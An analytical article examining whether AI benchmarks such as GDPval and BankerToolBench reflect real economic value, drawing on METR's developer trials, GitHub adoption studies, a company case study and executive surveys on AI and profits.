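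Future scores on BankerToolBench will be harder to interpret because Handshake AI has published the tasks and rubrics, though it asks developers not to train on them. Its own researchers trained two small open models on 80 of the tasks, with the rubric score as the reward, and tested them on the other 20. The larger model's average score rose from 3% to as much as 14%. The researchers saw no sign that it had learned to cheat, and a bank would want skills that carry over to unseen tasks. But if a model's score jumps in 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it has become better at banking work or was trained on the published tasks.

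In their Epoch AI review *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI that improves on RLI and GDPval to become more useful in practice. They also argue that even a high score would not mean AI could take over a digital profession, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained. This caution applies to RLI as much as to GDPval, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that depend on contact with the client, and freelancers have to find clients, agree on briefs and handle the changes clients ask for afterwards.

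## Time and money saved: GDPval's estimate and what workplaces show

In its September announcement, OpenAI wrote that the best models could complete GDPval tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". These figures count only the time a model takes to produce its files and the price of the computing. OpenAI acknowledged in the next sentence that they leave out human oversight, further rounds of work and the effort of fitting the result into a business.

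The ratio is also a poor measure of progress, because it fell sharply while graders liked the models' work more and more. Patwardhan and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was 327 times as fast as the experts and GPT-5 only 90 times as fast. In December, OpenAI reported a figure of just over 11 times for GPT-5.2.

### Adding the time to check the work

Patwardhan and colleagues give a more useful estimate in an appendix. They imagine a professional who hands a task to the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

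E[T] = M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time to review its work, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the task takes a person. H averages 404 minutes. For R they used the graders' average of 109 minutes.

GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per task, so the total is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional's time falls from 404 minutes to 360, a speedup of 1.12. GPT-4o was faster but won far less often, so a professional who tried it first would have taken 464 minutes in total, an hour longer than working without it.

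The attempt pays off when M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H, which means

w > (M + R)/H

For GPT-5 this is 113.5/404, or about 28%. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's models. The GPT-5.2 row uses the speed and score that OpenAI published in December and an assumed review time of 109 minutes, unchanged from before.

| Model | Win-or-tie rate | Model's time (minutes) | Break-even rate | Expected total (minutes) | Speedup |
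|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.2 | 27% | 464 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2.2 | 28% | 398 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 2.5 | 28% | 373 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 | 28% | 360 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 37 | 36% | 263 | 1.53 |

On this estimate, OpenAI's models went from wasting a professional's time to saving a little of it in April 2025, when o4-mini and o3 came out. Each extra point of win rate is worth about four minutes per task. GPT-5.2's 32 extra points therefore saved 129 minutes, but the model took up to 32 minutes longer to run, which leaves a gain of about 97. (The professional could do something else while the model runs, so this is a little harsh on GPT-5.2.)

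Savings in money are slightly larger than savings in time, because review costs $86 on average, compared with $361 for the task. An unaided expert costs 1.18 times as much as using GPT-5 and about 1.85 times as much as using GPT-5.2.

The formula also limits the speedup to a factor of 3.7. Even if a model won every comparison and took no time, the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking its work, so a factor of 100 is possible only if that check is skipped.

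### How far to trust the estimate

The win rates in the formula very probably include ties, although Patwardhan and colleagues define w as wins only. Counting ties makes sense, since a professional has no reason to redo a report as good as their own. But if only outright wins count, the speedup is 1.08 for GPT-5 and 1.16 for GPT-5.2, so most of the apparent gain in time saved between the two models comes from ties.

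In other respects, the estimate understates the savings from using models. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the professional discards every deliverable worse than their own and starts over, though raters found nearly half of GPT-5's losing deliverables acceptable. If the professional accepted everything usable, roughly 82% of GPT-5's work, the speedup would be about 2.2x. They also leave out the time someone would spend reviewing a human colleague's work.

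Other omissions favour the models. The formula leaves out the time spent writing the prompt, which an expert working alone doesn't need to do. GDPval's prompts are detailed, and if writing one took 45 minutes, GPT-5's entire saving would disappear.

The formula also multiplies the average loss rate by the average task length, which underestimates the time spent redoing work because models lose more often on long tasks. For example, if a model wins a one-hour task and loses a nine-hour one, the formula gives 2.5 hours of redoing per task (half of five hours), but the real average is 4.5 hours.

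GDPval's savings estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, its most serious omission, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 saves about $54 per task, and about 2% of its deliverables were catastrophic. If review caught none of these, an average cost of roughly $3,000 per mistake would cancel the saving. In law or medicine, a single error could cost far more.

The GDPval paper also estimates the time taken if the professional keeps asking the model until it succeeds. The expected time is then (M + R)/w, which gives GPT-5 a speedup of 1.39. This assumes that every attempt at a task has the same 39% chance of success, but a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. When GPT-5 was given a better prompt and picked the best of its own four attempts, its score rose by only 5 points. If the model can never do a task, a professional who kept asking would never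 finish.

GPT-5's estimated saving of 44 minutes is therefore too small to establish that it saved any time. GPT-5.2's estimated saving of 141 minutes leaves more room for error, but both estimates rely on a review time that OpenAI measured with graders who had no client waiting for the work.

### Developers who thought they were faster

METR directly measured how long software tasks took with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from large open-source projects. The tasks took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. The developers defined the tasks beforehand, so they could not look more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

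The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

Part of the explanation is that these developers knew their projects extremely well, having worked on them for five years on average. They already knew what to change, so the time to do a task themselves (H in OpenAI's formula) was small, while the time to review the AI's output (R) was not. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. GDPval's reviewers need only about a quarter as long to check a task as to do it, so an acceptance rate of 44% would be well above break-even there. If checking takes half as long as doing, the break-even is 50%. A suggestion is only part of a task,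 so the comparison is rough, but it shows how the same model can save one worker time but slow another down.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that AI slowed these developers down on this work. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think large speedups are possible. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial did not test GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, the newer models people were arguing over that autumn. It also covered only one period, so it could not show whether AI was getting more useful.

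METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell 31% within a year, from 1.19 to 0.82 for the returning developers. Better models may not account for all of that drop, because only ten of the 16 developers came back, the two confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the developers had gained months of practice with the tools.

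METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

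The design therefore works less well as the tools improve, because developers won't risk having to do by hand the tasks where AI saves the most time. METR believes that developers were probably sped up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it bases this mostly on conversations with them, and the first trial makes it hard to put much weight on what developers say about their own speed.

### More code, slightly more software

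*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, measures what developers produce instead of how long they take. It combines public activity on GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. It covers more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 and three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit files while the developer watches; and agents that work on a task alone.

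They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two changed. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations at successive stages of software development.

| Stage | Output after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
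| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Later generations of tools had larger effects. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%, the first kind of agent brought the total increase to 140%, and the second kind, which works alone, brought it to 180%. The effects also tracked the launches of major models. This is evidence from actual work that the tools kept improving through 2025, at least at producing code. Releases grew much less. Autocomplete added 10% and the first kind of agent another 20%, which already compounds to 32%, so the second kind seems to have added almost nothing to the number of finished products.

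Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by

G = [θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when its input from the earlier stage rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily that input can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and the two are poor substitutes.

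If θ is one half, a 2.8-fold increase at one stage becomes a 1.24-fold increase at the next, and even an infinite increase would become only a 1.26-fold one. Once code is plentiful, even a large improvement in writing it adds little to final output until something also eases the load on the people who review and release it. The 109 minutes of review set a similar ceiling in OpenAI's formula.

New apps have been coming out faster since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat faster on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

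Adoption was not random, and a developer may take up a new tool just as a busy project begins. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in trends before adoption, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. Their comparison with the previous year also counts anything else that made developers more active in the meantime as an effect of AI. They observe little of the software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the value.

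### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines that kind of work inside one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of each developer's AI use.

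The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise would have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for whatever affected everyone in a given month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 at April 2026 levels of use.

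Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with use, doubling after about nine months in the simpler version of the analysis. An evaluation that stopped after a few weeks would have found a modest effect. The gain was 44% in newer code and 12% in older code, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the slowdown METR found in mature projects.

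He and colleagues found that the median pull request nearly doubled in size. It would have shrunk if developers had gamed the public target by splitting the same work into more pull requests. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues point out that none of this shows how valuable the extra code was.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over the reviewing that humans no longer did. Reversals of merged changes did not become more common, but they reveal only faults that someone notices quickly.

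The company had reduced R, the review time in OpenAI's formula. Halving R would raise GPT-5's speedup from 1.12 to 1.32, as much as adding 13 points to its win rate. Firms can get that speedup without better models, at the risk of letting more mistakes through. Spending on the AI tool Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

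The period includes the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but He and colleagues could not separate the models' contribution from that of practice. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as for the real releases, so their method was picking up the general rise in use. The estimated average effect of adoption also varies with the method, from 42% in the baseline analysis to 14% and 18% in two stricter ones, and the 18% estimate is not statistically significant. He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for the industry because the company gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools and had many new projects.

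### Earnings

Surveys of executives can show how companies are using AI, though they measure model performance less directly than task evaluations do. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

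Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* reports on a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, carried out between early May and early June 2026. While 80% said that AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% said that it had raised their company's operating profit at all, almost the same share as in 2025.

Real individual gains may be lost before they reach the accounts, as they were in Demirer and colleagues' data, or some of the individual gains may be imaginary, as they were for METR's developers. The survey can't be used to tell which, because both answers come from people's impressions. The same doubt about individual gains applies to OpenAI's statement, in the GPT-5.2 announcement, that the average business user of ChatGPT reports saving 40 to 60 minutes a day.

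The survey also covers no particular model, and its question about profit is coarse, since the 37% would not change if the companies that already benefited began to benefit twice as much. Diario TI also cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, based on almost 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of firms used AI and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. Most of that period came before the models of late 2025.

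### Why flat earnings and rising scores can coexist

The share of firms reporting any profit from AI barely changed between the two surveys, while GDPval's best score rose from 48% in September 2025 to 85% the following April. The strongest version of the stall claim needs this kind of evidence, with the same question repeated at two dates. But the share of firms reporting a profit can't distinguish a stall from progress, because it stayed flat while models improved and would also have stayed flat if they had stopped improving.

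The effect could be too small to notice. If an employee spends a fifth of their time on tasks like GDPval's, GPT-5 would, by OpenAI's formula, save 11% of that time, or about 2% of the working week. If half the staff used it, the company would save about 1% of its total working time, and would benefit only if people did something valuable with the time saved. One should therefore have expected flat figures in 2025 even if every GDPval score was right.

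This defence is weaker by 2026, because the same arithmetic gives a saving of about 7% of the working week for GPT-5.2, which is large enough for a company to notice. The nine months reported by He and colleagues roughly indicate how long the delay might last at a company keen on AI, and slower companies will take longer. If large companies that scaled up agents in 2026 still report no increase in profit in 2028, the delay will be a poor explanation, and it will be more likely that the scores overstate what the models are worth.

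A rising score is equally weak evidence of economic gain. o4-mini's win-or-tie rate was more than twice GPT-4o's, but OpenAI estimates that this only took a professional from losing an hour per task to breaking even. The same improvement from a higher starting score would have saved over an hour. The value of a gain in score therefore depends on where the model starts and how long its work takes to check, and the size of the gain reflects neither. It also depends on demand for more of the product, which the makers of the new apps have so far mostly failed to find.
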